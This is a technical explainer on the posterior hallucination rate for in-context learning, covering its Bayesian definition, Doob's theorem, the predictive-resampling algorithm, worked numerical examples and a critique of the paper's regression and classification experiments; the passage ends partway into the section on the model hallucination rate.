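# The posterior hallucination rate: estimating how often a model hallucinates in in-context learning

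## What counts as a hallucination, and what the rate measures

The posterior hallucination rate (PHR) is an estimate of how often a generative model, after seeing a few worked examples of a task, will answer a new question in a way that is unlikely under the task the examples imply. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues proposed it for situations in which nobody has an answer key, in *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, presented at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference. Six of the eight authors worked at Columbia University and two in OATML, a machine learning group at Oxford.

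The paper's first example is a news-sorting task. The prompt contains four news snippets labeled Sports, Science, World and Business, then a fifth snippet about two defeated British canoeists, with its label left blank. Llama-2-7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023, filled in the blank 24 times. Six of the 24 responses differed from the correct label, Sports, so the hallucination rate was 25%. Three of those six were "Olympics", which is wrong because it is not one of the task's four labels, though it is hardly a false description of the story. Counting these errors required someone who knew the correct label. The PHR is meant to estimate the hallucination rate when no one knows it.

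### In-context learning as averaging over tasks

In-context learning means that a model performs a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The examples form the context, $\mathcal{D}_n = ((x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n))$, where each $x_i$ is a query and $y_i$ is its response. Given a new query $x$, the model generates a response $y$ from its distribution $p_\theta(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}_n)$.

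The Bayesian reading supposes that behind every task there is a mechanism, written $f$: an unobserved rule or distribution that generates responses to queries. Some mechanisms are more common than others, and this gives a prior over them. Seeing the context turns the prior into a posterior, $P(f \mid \mathcal{D}_n)$, which puts more weight on mechanisms that fit the examples. The ideal prediction then averages over mechanisms, weighted by the posterior:

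$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}_n) = \int p(y \mid x, f)\, dP(f \mid \mathcal{D}_n)$$

Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive. The reading assumes that the model's distribution $p_\theta$ comes close to it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two mechanisms remain plausible after the four news examples. A "section" mechanism assigns every story to one of four newspaper sections and always labels the canoeing story Sports. A "topic" mechanism names any subject that fits and labels the same story Olympics with probability 0.8 and Sports with probability 0.2. If the posterior weights are 0.7 for the section mechanism and 0.3 for the topic mechanism, the posterior predictive probability of Sports is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and that of Olympics is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. A model that computed this average would answer "Olympics" about a quarter of the time because four examples do not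 determine the task.

The assumption that mechanisms exist is easy to satisfy. A language model deals with a finite number of possible query-response pairs, so as long as the examples are independent given the task, $f$ can be the list of probabilities of all those pairs. The claim that a trained model approximates the posterior predictive is much stronger, and Jesson and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume it.

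There is some reason to expect in-context learning to resemble Bayesian inference. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued that a model must work out what a document is about to continue it coherently, and that the same ability lets it work out what the examples in a prompt have in common. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation. *TabMosaic* (2026), a paper on generating tables, gives the general argument that a sequence model trained by maximum likelihood on data from a mixture of tasks approximates the posterior predictive for that mixture "at its optimum". Real models may not reach the optimum, and their training text is not a tidy mixture of tasks. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether large language models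 perform implicit Bayesian inference.

### Likely sets and the two rates

Suppose for a moment that the mechanism is in plain view. Jesson and colleagues define a $(1-\epsilon)$-likely set for $f$ and $x$ as any set $A$ of responses with

$$P(Y \in A \mid f, x) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

and a hallucination as a response outside that set. Epsilon is a threshold that the user picks. In their regression example the responses follow a normal distribution around a line and epsilon is 0.05. The likely set can then be the interval from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile, and anything outside it is a hallucination.

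Taken alone, the definition is too loose. One could cut a thin band with probability 0.05 out of the middle of that normal distribution and keep everything else, and the remainder would qualify as a 95% likely set that makes the most typical responses hallucinations. Jesson and colleagues therefore rank responses by their log probability under the mechanism and keep the top of the ranking:

$$y \in A(f, x) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad Q_\epsilon(f, x) \le \log p(y \mid x, f)$$

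Here $Q_\epsilon(f,x)$ is the $\epsilon$-quantile of the log probability, over responses that the mechanism itself generates.

The true hallucination rate (THR) is the probability that the model's response falls outside the likely set of the real mechanism $f^\star$:

$$h^\star_\epsilon(f^\star, x) = \int \mathbb{1}\{y \notin A(f^\star, x)\}\, dP(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}_n)$$

Nobody observes $f^\star$, so the THR is usually out of reach. The PHR replaces it with an average over the mechanisms that the context leaves plausible:

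$$h_\epsilon(x) = \int h^\star_\epsilon(f, x)\, dP(f \mid \mathcal{D}_n)$$

In words: draw a response from the posterior predictive, separately draw a mechanism from the posterior, and check whether the response is improbable under that mechanism. The PHR is the share of such draws that fail the check. (A language model does not expose its posterior over mechanisms, so the practical method has the model generate further examples of the task and uses those in place of $f$.)

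In the invented news case with epsilon at 0.05, "Olympics" is impossible under the section mechanism, so the THR is 0.24 if that mechanism is the real one. Under the topic mechanism, both labels are probable enough that neither counts as a hallucination. The PHR is therefore 0.7 × 0.24 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.168. This figure correctly summarizes what the four examples support, but it underestimates the error rate on the real task because it includes a 0.3 weight on the topic mechanism, which is wrong in this case.

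It is important that the check uses a mechanism rather than the posterior predictive. "Olympics" has probability 0.24 under the posterior predictive, so it is not improbable there and counts as a hallucination only against the section mechanism. A rate that compared responses with the likely set of the posterior predictive would also be nearly useless, because for a continuous response, a share epsilon of the model's own draws would fall outside that set by construction, however many examples the context contained.

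### A case with exact numbers

A problem simpler than any in the paper allows an exact calculation. Each response is a fixed unknown mean $\mu$ plus normal noise with variance 1. The prior on $\mu$ is flat, so no value is favoured in advance, and epsilon is 0.05. The mechanism here is $\mu$, and its likely set is every number within 1.96 of $\mu$.

After $n$ observations with average $\bar{y}$, the posterior for $\mu$ is normal with mean $\bar{y}$ and variance $1/n$. The posterior predictive has the same mean and variance $1 + 1/n$, since it adds fresh noise to the uncertainty about $\mu$. The PHR takes one independent draw from each, so the gap between response and mean has variance $1 + 2/n$, and

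$$\text{PHR} = 2\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1 + 2/n}}\right)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

| Observations $n$ | Posterior standard deviation of $\mu$ | PHR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.258 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.166 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.052 |

The rate falls towards epsilon rather than zero, because even a model that had the mechanism exactly right would generate responses with the proper amount of noise, and at epsilon 0.05, 5% of those would land in the tails. A PHR of 0.052 is therefore nearly the best possible score here, and more examples could remove only the excess over 0.05.

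In the same case, the PHR can differ widely from the THR for a particular context. With one observation, the PHR is always 0.258. The THR is 0.166 if that observation equals the real mean, but about 0.51 if it is two standard deviations away, because the model then centres its predictions in the wrong place. The PHR is the same either way because nothing in the context shows how far the observation is from the real mean.

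### Epsilon when the answers are labels

When the answers are labels instead of numbers, the choice of epsilon can decide whether a common answer counts as a hallucination. Suppose the mechanism is fully known and gives two labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, as when human annotators split 60 to 40 on a borderline film review. At epsilon 0.05, a label drops out of the likely set only if its probability is below 0.05, so both labels stay in, and a model that answers with either one has a hallucination rate of zero. At epsilon 0.75, the likely set needs to hold only a quarter of the probability. The 0.6 label is enough, so the 0.4 label counts as a hallucination, and a model that reproduces the mechanism perfectly has a hallucination rate of 0.4.

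With two labels, any epsilon above 0.5 excludes all but the most probable label, barring an exact tie. With four labels, as in the news task, the most probable label has a probability above 0.25 unless all four tie. The other three then total less than 0.75, so an epsilon of 0.75 excludes them all.

Jesson and colleagues set epsilon to 0.75 when they compare the PHR with ordinary error rates on labelled datasets, because an error rate treats one answer as correct and every other answer as a mistake. They note that the error rate is an imperfect target because it ignores variability inherent in the task. The PHR mostly excludes this variability at epsilon 0.05 but includes it at 0.75, where it mixes uncertainty about the task with noise that more examples can't remove. A PHR therefore means very little unless its epsilon is also reported.

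### Truth and likelihood come apart

Whether a response counts as a hallucination depends on the mechanism, not on the facts. Jesson and colleagues illustrate this with integrals. The integral of $x^2$ from −3 to 3 is 18, which a capable model could write as 18, eighteen, 9+9 or XVIII. If the mechanism allows any correct form, the variation among these is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains once the mechanism is known. (The likely set is based on a ranking of exact responses, though, so XVIII could fall outside it merely because people seldom write it.) If the user instead wants reduced fractions and supplies two solved integrals with the answers 1295/4 and 0/1, Jesson and colleagues consider 54/3 as plausible, given those examples, as the 18/1 that the user wants. Although 54/3 is arithmetically correct, it is a hallucination under the intended mechanism. Uncertainty about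 which mechanism applies is epistemic, and more data can reduce it. For instance, a third example with the answer 60/1 might make it clear that the user wants reduced fractions.

The answer 0/1 in that prompt is a mistake, since the integral of $x^6$ from −2 to 2 is 256/7. The mistake is instructive because the context is the only evidence about the mechanism, so a prompt full of wrong integrals is evidence for a mechanism that generates them.

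If a prompt's examples pair questions with popular misconceptions and the next question asks for the capital of Australia, the false answer "Sydney" is likely under the task's mechanism and so is not a hallucination, while the true answer "Canberra" is improbable and counts as one. This definition is reasonable for sorting news or extracting fields from forms, where the user wants the model to stick to the task. But a low PHR does not assure a user that a statement about the world is correct unless the task's mechanism makes true answers likely.

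### Too little context and missing capability

A model can fail at an in-context task because the examples don't give enough information to identify the task, or because it cannot do the task however many examples it sees. Jesson and colleagues call the first kind of uncertainty "special" epistemic uncertainty and the second "general", and they designed the PHR for the first kind. Both patterns appear in their results for Llama-2-7B. As the number of examples grows, its error rate falls well below that of random guessing on film-review sentiment, subjectivity and news topics, but levels off close to random guessing on WNLI, a test of what a pronoun refers to.

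A single wrong answer is not enough to identify why a model failed. A model that gives 42 for the integral of $x^2$ may be unable to integrate, or it may be able to but need a better prompt, such as one with examples that write out the antiderivative at both limits before giving the result. More context would help in the second case, which Jesson and colleagues count as special epistemic uncertainty. If no prompt would help, they call the uncertainty general, and they give the example of a model that answers an integration question with "Dua Lipa".

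The PHR can completely fail to detect a lack of capability, a gap that Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024) address in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* One of their tasks asks whether two medical questions mean the same thing, and Llama-2-7B answers at random on average. In the pair they print, both questions ask how dementia can cause a dysfunction of the autonomic nervous system, yet half of the model's responses are "different". Such a model behaves like a mechanism that gives each label probability one half. Neither label is improbable under that mechanism, so at epsilon 0.05 the PHR can be near zero while half the answers are wrong. They propose a statistical test of whether held-out real examples look typical of what the model generates, which again requires some known answers.

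In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2025) prove a similar split for regression with squared error. They divide a model's expected in-context error into a "Bayes Gap", the distance between the trained model and the ideal Bayesian predictor, and a "Posterior Variance", which does not depend on the model and shrinks as the context grows. In the unknown-mean case above, the posterior variance is the $1/n$ that drives the PHR down towards epsilon. The PHR responds to this kind of uncertainty, and using it relies on the Bayes gap being small. The parallel is loose, since their proofs concern a simplified transformer and a different measure of error. One of their results is still a useful warning, because it shows that only the Bayes gap grows when the inputs in a prompt differ from those in training.

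### Other definitions of hallucination

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which is closer to what most people mean by the word. It divides plausible outputs into valid ones and errors, and the error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. In one of its examples, a model gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts. A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps the same division. Some outputs are hallucinations under this definition but not under the PHR, and vice versa. "Olympics" is not a falsehood about the canoeists, but it falls outside the news task's likely set. "I don't know" is a valid output for Kalai and colleagues, but under the PHR it is a hallucination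 in any task whose mechanism never produces it.

Semantic entropy is more similar to the PHR, and the two share two authors. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample several answers to a question, group those that imply each other, and compute the entropy over the groups, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. High entropy is a sign of what they call a confabulation, a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their measure needs no worked examples, and it accounts for differences in phrasing, which the PHR's likely sets do not.

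However, semantic entropy does not distinguish variation that the task permits from variation that comes from not knowing the task. Jesson and colleagues describe a prompt that leaves both the function and the value of its integral blank. Good answers differ widely in meaning, so semantic entropy is high, even though all of them may be likely under the mechanism of integration. Similarly, the entropy of the 60–40 labels stays at 0.97 bits however many examples the model sees, while the PHR at epsilon 0.05 goes to zero. Neither measure will detect an error that a model has absorbed from its training data and repeats on every attempt, with or without further examples.

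## The theorem and the sampling algorithm

The formula for the PHR uses the mechanism $f$ twice, once to average over the posterior $P(f \mid \mathcal{D}_n)$ and once to check a response against the likelihood $p(y \mid x, f)$. A language model provides neither distribution. In the news case, for example, we cannot query it for the probability of "Olympics" under the section mechanism alone. Jesson and colleagues use generated examples instead, which they justify with a theorem that the mathematician Joseph Doob published in 1949.

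### Doob's theorem

Suppose someone takes a coin from a bag of coins with different biases and tosses it. After ten tosses an observer can only guess which coin it is. If the tosses never stopped, the share of heads would settle at the coin's bias and the observer would know. Doob's theorem extends this to almost any kind of mechanism. Draw a mechanism $F$ from a prior, let it generate independent examples forever, and with probability 1 the examples reveal which mechanism it was. In symbols, for a numerical function $g$ of the mechanism,

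$$\lim_{N \to \infty} \mathbb{E}\left[g(F) \mid (X_1, Y_1), \dots, (X_N, Y_N)\right] = g(F)$$

The left side is the average of $g$ over the posterior after $N$ examples, and the right side is the value of $g$ at the mechanism that produced those examples.

Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, gives a full proof, since Doob's own justification was "hardly even a sketch". Apart from measurability, a technical condition, the theorem requires that different mechanisms generate different data and that $g$ has a finite average under the prior. Both are easy to satisfy for a language model. If $f$ is the list of probabilities of all query-response pairs, two different mechanisms generate different data by definition, and a probability can't exceed 1, so its average is finite. The assumptions that the examples are independent given the mechanism and that the predictions come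 from a real Bayesian posterior are harder to satisfy.

The guarantee also covers only mechanisms to which the prior gives some weight. Miller discusses the extreme case of a prior with all its weight on a single mechanism. The theorem still applies, but no amount of data from a different mechanism would move the posterior. The PHR remains valid because it averages over whatever the posterior is, but it can be far from the THR if the model's prior excludes the real task.

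### Drawing a mechanism without writing it down

There are two ways to extend a context into an infinite dataset. The first is to draw a mechanism from the posterior and use it to generate the remaining examples. The second is to draw one example from the posterior predictive, add it to the context, and repeat with the longer context. Both produce the same distribution over datasets because the posterior predictive at each step is an average over the mechanisms that are still plausible. By Doob's theorem, each infinite dataset determines one mechanism. Generating examples one at a time therefore amounts to drawing a mechanism from the posterior without writing it down explicitly.

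Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021; journal version 2023) named this procedure predictive resampling in *Martingale posterior distributions*. They illustrate it with ten observations from a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, and a standard normal prior on the mean, which give a posterior mean of 1.84. In each run, they generated 1,000 further observations one at a time and updated the posterior mean after each. The mean fluctuated at first and then settled, at a different value each time. The spread of the final values was very close to that of the exact posterior, which has a standard deviation of 0.30.

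Fong and colleagues start from a rule for predicting the next observation, with no prior or likelihood. They treat the distribution of final values as a posterior in its own right, which they call the martingale posterior. The rule must have the martingale property, which means that its predictions do not change on average when a generated observation is added to the data. Exact Bayesian predictions always have this property, but other rules may not.

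The simplest such rule is to copy an observation at random from the data so far. This gives the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) treats predictive resampling as a generalization of it. Statisticians have since applied predictive resampling to time series, quantile regression and mixture models, according to *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026). Jesson and colleagues describe their algorithm as a special case of the one by Fong and colleagues, but it uses a language model as the prediction rule and has a different purpose.

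### The theorem for the hallucination rate

Write $\mathcal{D}_N$ for the context after generated examples have extended it from $n$ to $N$. Theorem 2 of the hallucination paper states that, under the conditions of Doob's theorem,

$$h_\epsilon(x) = \iint \mathbb{1}\left\{\lim_{N \to \infty} \log p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}_N) < Q_\epsilon(\mathcal{D}_\infty, x)\right\} dP(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}_n)\, dP(\mathcal{D}_{n+1:\infty} \mid \mathcal{D}_n)$$

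where $Q_\epsilon(\mathcal{D}_\infty, x)$ is the $\epsilon$-quantile of the limiting log probability, over responses from the limiting prediction. The mechanism has disappeared from the formula. Every term that remains is a prediction given some examples, which is what a language model computes.

The proof removes $f$ from the likelihood, then from the threshold, then from the average.

1. Fix a query and a response, and let $g(f) = p(y \mid x, f)$. The posterior average of this function after $N$ examples is just the posterior predictive probability of $y$. By Doob's theorem it converges to $p(y \mid x, f)$, so the prediction after an endless dataset can stand in for the likelihood. (This step treats the new query as uninformative about the mechanism. An endless dataset would in any case swamp whatever the query revealed.)
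2. The threshold $Q_\epsilon(f, x)$ depends on the responses that $f$ generates. Once $f$ is fixed, the generated dataset has no further bearing on the next response, so conditioning on the dataset as well changes nothing. A second use of Doob's theorem, on the probability that the log probability falls at or below a given value, then removes $f$ from the threshold.
3. The condition inside the integral now depends on the mechanism only through the dataset. Averaging over mechanisms and their datasets therefore gives the same result as averaging over datasets alone, and the posterior predictive generates those one example at a time.

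### The algorithm

No model can generate an endless dataset, so Jesson and colleagues stop at $N$ examples. They also put the model's distribution $p_\theta$ in place of $p$ throughout. For a query $x$ and a context of $n$ examples, the procedure is:

1. Extend the context. The model generates a new query and its response, both go into the prompt, and the model generates the next pair, until the prompt holds $N$ examples.
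2. Set the threshold. Given the extended context, the model generates $K$ responses to $x$. Take the $\epsilon$-quantile of their log probabilities.
3. Count hallucinations. Given only the original context, the model generates another $K$ responses to $x$. Score each one by its log probability given the extended context, and find the share that scores below the threshold.
4. Repeat all this for $M$ separate extensions and average the $M$ shares.

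The paper's Algorithm 2 sets the threshold and does the counting to estimate the THR, under the assumption that the extension has revealed the real mechanism. Algorithm 1 is the outer loop that generates the extensions and averages the resulting estimates.

The responses being tested are sampled from the original context because that is all the model will have when it answers the user's question. Each extension is a separate guess about what the task might be. When the context leaves little doubt about the task, the extensions agree with each other and with the responses. The more doubt there is, the more often an extension and a response reflect different tasks, which raises the count of hallucinations.

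The model has to generate new queries as well as new responses. *Variational predictive resampling* (Battaglia, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) points out that statisticians who use predictive resampling for regression typically avoid generating new inputs by resampling the ones they already have. Generated queries can fail to quite fit the task. For example, when the task was to classify sentences about films as subjective or objective, the model generated one sentence that describes a movie theater instead of a movie.

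### A small case by hand

The invented news case from the previous section is small enough to trace. The section mechanism (weight 0.7) always labels the canoeing story Sports, and the topic mechanism (weight 0.3) labels it Olympics with probability 0.8. Suppose that for any other story, the topic mechanism uses one of the four section names with probability 0.2. Epsilon is 0.05. To keep the trace short, $M$ is 3, $K$ is 10, and each extension adds five examples.

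The topic mechanism would produce five section names in a row with probability $0.2^5$, or 0.00032. If all five generated labels are section names, the weight of the topic mechanism therefore drops to about 0.00014, and the probability of "Olympics" drops to 0.00011. A single generated label like "Elections" rules out the section mechanism, and "Olympics" then has probability 0.8.

| Generated labels | Log probability of Sports | Log probability of Olympics | Threshold | Responses from the original context | Share below threshold |
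|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business, World, Sports, Science, World | −0.0001 | −9.1 | −0.0001 | 8 Sports, 2 Olympics | 0.2 |
| Elections, Retail, World, Tennis, Wildlife | −1.6 | −0.2 | −1.6 | 7 Sports, 3 Olympics | 0 |
| World, Science, Business, Business, Sports | −0.0001 | −9.1 | −0.0001 | 7 Sports, 3 Olympics | 0.3 |

In the first row, all ten responses given the extended context are "Sports", so the threshold is the log probability of "Sports", and both "Olympics" responses fall below it. In the second row, eight of the ten responses given the extended context are "Olympics" and two are "Sports". The 0.05-quantile of ten values is the lowest value, so the threshold is again the log probability of "Sports". No response scores lower, so none counts as a hallucination.

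The three shares average 0.167, and the exact PHR is 0.168. They are this close because the example uses conveniently chosen draws. An estimate from only three random extensions would often be below 0.1 or above 0.2.

### Cost and access

For the language tasks, Jesson and colleagues set $M = 10$, $N - n = 5$ and $K = 50$. Estimating the PHR for one question therefore requires generating 50 examples and 1,000 responses, 500 with extended contexts and 500 with the original context, whereas answering the question normally requires only one response.

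For classification, the 1,000 responses take relatively little computation because the first token (a word or a piece of one) is enough to identify each label in these datasets. The model generates only that token, and one pass over a prompt yields the probabilities of all possible first tokens. Generating the 50 examples probably takes most of the computation, since each contains a whole news snippet, review sentence or question pair. The experiments used 50 random seeds per dataset, and each seed took between 20 minutes and four hours on graphics cards with 40 to 48 GB of memory.

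The method requires sampling continuations of a prompt and obtaining the log probability of a given response after a given prompt. It does not use weights, gradients or internal activations, or a second model to judge the answers. A service that returns only text does not provide the log probabilities, but when there are only a few possible labels, a user could estimate the probabilities by repeated sampling, which takes more computation.

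### What the estimate approximates

Jesson and colleagues list three sources of error: the algorithm uses the model's predictions in place of the true posterior predictive, estimates the integrals and quantiles from a finite number of samples, and stops generating at $N$ examples.

Using the model's predictions does no harm for the $K$ responses from the original context, because the user wants to know about the answers this model gives. But it does matter for the extensions and the scores. If the model's generated examples don't resemble draws from a posterior over tasks, the theorem no longer connects the result to the PHR, and taking more samples won't help.

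Sampling error is easier to control. In the news case, $M = 10$ and $K = 50$ would estimate the true value of 0.168 with a standard error of about 0.04, mostly because there are only ten extensions. A small $K$ causes a different problem, because at epsilon 0.05 the threshold depends on the few least probable responses in the sample. After the "Elections" extension, ten responses would all be "Olympics" about one time in nine, which would set the threshold too high and wrongly count every "Sports" response as a hallucination. With 50 responses, the threshold would be too high about once in 800 extensions.

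### The effect of stopping early

The paper has no formula for the error from stopping at $N$, but the unknown-mean case from the previous section, with its flat prior and noise variance of 1, allows an exact one. Given the original $n$ observations, the average of the extended dataset varies around the original average with variance $1/n - 1/N$. The response under test varies around the same point with variance $1 + 1/n$, so the gap between the two has variance $1 + 2/n - 1/N$. The prediction from the extended dataset has variance $1 + 1/N$, and its likely set at epsilon 0.05 is every number within $1.96\sqrt{1 + 1/N}$ of the extended average. The estimate, with perfect sampling, is therefore

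$$2\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(1.96\sqrt{\frac{1 + 1/N}{1 + 2/n - 1/N}}\right)\right)$$

With no generated examples, $N$ equals $n$ and the estimate is 0.05 for any context, because the check compares the model's responses with its own likely set. With two observations, five generated examples raise the estimate to 0.124 and 100 raise it to 0.163; the limit is 0.166. The table shows results for five generated examples at the context lengths that Jesson and colleagues use for language tasks.

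| Observations $n$ | Estimate with five generated examples | Exact PHR | Share of the excess over 0.05 recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.124 | 0.166 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.110 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.060 | 0.080 | 35% |
| 16 | 0.053 | 0.065 | 22% |
| 32 | 0.051 | 0.057 | 13% |

Stopping early biases the estimate down in every row. The absolute error is largest for short contexts, at 0.042 for two observations and 0.006 for 32. But only the PHR's excess over epsilon carries information about the context, and five generated examples recover a smaller share of that excess as the context grows. The share is roughly $(N - n)/(N + 1)$, because five new observations add much less information to a context of 32 than to a context of two.

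With labels, the estimate can be too low or too high. In the news case, again with perfect sampling, one generated example gives an estimate of 0, because "Olympics" still has a probability of 0.063 after a single section name, which is above epsilon. Two generated examples give 0.171, slightly more than the exact 0.168, and with five the difference is negligible. Two mechanisms this different are easy to tell apart, whereas an unknown mean can take a continuum of values. Five generated examples may therefore be enough for a task with a few distinct readings but far too few for one with many similar readings.

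The direction of the error is certain for a related measure, aleatoric uncertainty. Jesson and colleagues show that the same extensions can estimate it by replacing the count of hallucinations with the entropy of the response given the extended context. Subtracting this from the entropy given the original context leaves the epistemic part. In *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) prove that for a Bayesian model, conditioning on any finite set of generated answers can only overstate the aleatoric part and understate the epistemic part. The error equals the information about the mechanism that one more response would still provide. They also object to the amount of computation that long generated sequences require, and instead search for a few extra queries whose answers would minimize this error.

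In the unknown-mean case, recovering 90% of the excess takes about $9(n + 1)$ generated examples, or 297 for a context of 32. This fits a more general result by Battaglia and colleagues that the number of generated observations must grow faster than $n$ for the error to vanish, because otherwise the original data keep too much weight in the final value. Fong and colleagues generate 5,000 observations by default, which is practical for their method because each step is a quick numerical update.

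A language model has room for far fewer examples. Llama-2 can take in 4,096 tokens at once, and the experiments allow queries of up to 116 tokens, so 32 original and five generated queries of the maximum length would exceed the limit. Most queries are shorter, but hundreds of generated examples still would not fit. Longer extensions also rely more on the model's own predictions, since each generated example becomes part of the evidence for the next.

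## Experiments on regression and text classification

Jesson and colleagues first tested the algorithm on artificial regression problems. They had created the mechanisms themselves, so they could compute the true hallucination rate (THR) and compare the PHR with it. They then moved to text classification with pre-trained language models, where nobody can compute the THR, so they used stand-ins for it.

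### Regression on random functions

Each mechanism in the first experiment is a small neural network with random weights, which defines a function of one variable. Queries are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and each response is the function's value plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Jesson and colleagues generated 8,000 functions with 2,000 examples each and trained a transformer on them from scratch, using the Llama-2 architecture modified to take in and predict numbers instead of tokens. The training data was therefore a mixture of tasks, as the theory assumes.

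The test used 200 new functions from the same generator. With epsilon at 0.05, a response is a hallucination if it lies more than 0.196 from the function's value. The THR was the share of hallucinations among 2,000 responses sampled from the trained transformer. The PHR estimate used 40 extensions ($M$) of 100 generated examples each ($N - n$), with 2,000 responses per extension ($K$).

The two rates rose and fell together. In one case the context had examples at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and both rates dipped at those points and were higher away from them. With 100 examples, both were low everywhere. Averaged over the test functions, both fell as the context grew.

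However, the PHR was too low on average, particularly for longer contexts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure the user. As contexts grew, the PHR also became a weaker predictor of the THR for individual functions, as measured by R², the share of the variation in the THR that a straight-line function of the PHR accounts for. Some of that decline may be harmless, since the true rates should vary less with long contexts, leaving less to predict. The PHR was most accurate for short contexts, where hallucinations are most common.

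### Why the estimate was too low

The first version of the paper, from June 2024, considered four explanations. A transformer may be sensitive to the order of its examples, although training on shuffled sequences should reduce this. There may be too few samples, or the extensions may be too short. Finally, the trained transformer may differ from the ideal Bayesian predictor, the explanation Jesson and colleagues favoured at the time. The final version keeps this last explanation and adds that the THR and the PHR are distinct quantities, so "some degree of bias is to be expected" even from a perfect estimate of the PHR.

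The added explanation works for individual contexts, where the two rates can differ widely, but not for averages. The PHR is by definition the posterior mean of the THR. If the test functions come from the prior, averaging over functions and contexts gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[h^\star_\epsilon(F, x)\right] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}\left[h^\star_\epsilon(F, x) \mid \mathcal{D}_n\right]\Big] = \mathbb{E}\left[h_\epsilon(x)\right]$$

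The left side is the average THR and the right side is the average PHR. For example, in the unknown-mean case with one observation, the THR averaged over all possible observations is 0.258, which equals the PHR. Chance could produce a small gap in an average over 200 functions, but it is unlikely to explain a gap that widens as the context grows.

The equation holds for any response distribution, as long as both sides use the same one and the mechanisms come from the true posterior. In the experiment, the trained transformer supplied the responses for both rates, so the average gap must come from the part of the algorithm that replaces the mechanism, namely the generated extensions and the thresholds and scores based on them.

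Short extensions would bias the estimate down, and more so for long contexts, as the truncation calculation in the previous section showed. But Jesson and colleagues report that the underestimation persisted when they varied $M$, $K$ and $N$, and, in the first version, that generating more than 100 examples reduced it very little. This makes sampling error and truncation unlikely as the main causes, though it doesn't fully rule out truncation, because longer extensions from an imperfect model could introduce new errors that cancel the gain.

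The remaining explanation is model misfit, and a small misfit would be enough. Suppose the context is so long that further examples no longer change the transformer's predictions, and that these are centred correctly but have a standard deviation of 0.12 (an invented figure) instead of the true 0.1. About 10% of the transformer's responses then fall outside the real band of ±0.196, so the THR is 0.10. The algorithm instead compares the responses with the transformer's own band of ±0.235. Only 5% fall outside that band, so the PHR is 0.05. Increasing $M$, $K$ or $N$ would not remove this difference.

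This would also fit their finding that the PHR became a better predictor for long contexts when they computed it with epsilon at 0.1 and left epsilon at 0.05 for the THR. In the invented case, that change would raise the PHR to exactly the right value. But it isn't a practical correction, because a user who doesn't know the THR can't tell how much to change epsilon.

### Regression with exact posteriors

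Jesson and colleagues also trained the same architecture on two easier problems, straight lines and cubic polynomials with normally distributed coefficients. Both problems have an exact formula for the posterior. The researchers tested contexts of one, two and eight examples.

The first test was whether the transformer's predictions were calibrated after it had extended the context by 30 generated examples. If predictions are calibrated, 10% of real responses fall below the predicted 10th percentile, 50% below the predicted median, and so on. Averaged over all percentiles, the predictions departed from this ideal by less than 4 percentage points at every context length, so the generated examples had not made them drift badly.

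In the second test, they compared the estimated PHR with a PHR computed from the exact posterior, and the two were close. They conclude that the algorithm works as intended and that the earlier underestimation arose because the THR and the PHR are different quantities.

The first conclusion is reasonable for these problems, but the second does not follow. A transformer with the invented misfit above would have a calibration error of 2.9 points, well within the reported range, even though its THR is twice its PHR. It would also pass the second test, because the exact PHR is computed with responses from the ideal predictor instead of the transformer, so for a long context it would be about 0.05, the same as the estimate. The follow-up also used easier functions and contexts of at most eight examples, whereas the underestimation was worst for long contexts. Comparing the average PHR with the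 average THR on the same lines and cubics would be a more direct check. If the averages differed, the "distinct quantities" explanation could not account for it.

### Six text-classification tasks

For the language experiments, Jesson and colleagues used Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, a slightly larger model that Google released in 2024. Both are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The six datasets were:

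- SST2: is a phrase from a film review positive or negative?
- Subjectivity: is a sentence about a film subjective or objective?
- AG News: does a news item belong under World, Sports, Business or Science?
- Medical QP: do two medical questions mean the same thing? Doctors wrote the pairs so that matching questions look different and non-matching ones look alike.
- RTE: does one sentence follow from another?
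- WNLI: does a sentence still follow after a noun replaces its pronoun?

Each context had 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 examples, with balanced labels. For each length and dataset, the researchers drew 50 contexts and tested 10 queries with each, for a total of 500 cases. The algorithm used the settings from the previous section, including five generated examples per extension.

### Agreement with the model hallucination rate

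The first stand-in for the THR is the model hallucination rate (MHR). It follows the same recipe as the PHR but extends the context with real examples from the dataset, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}$, instead of generated ones:

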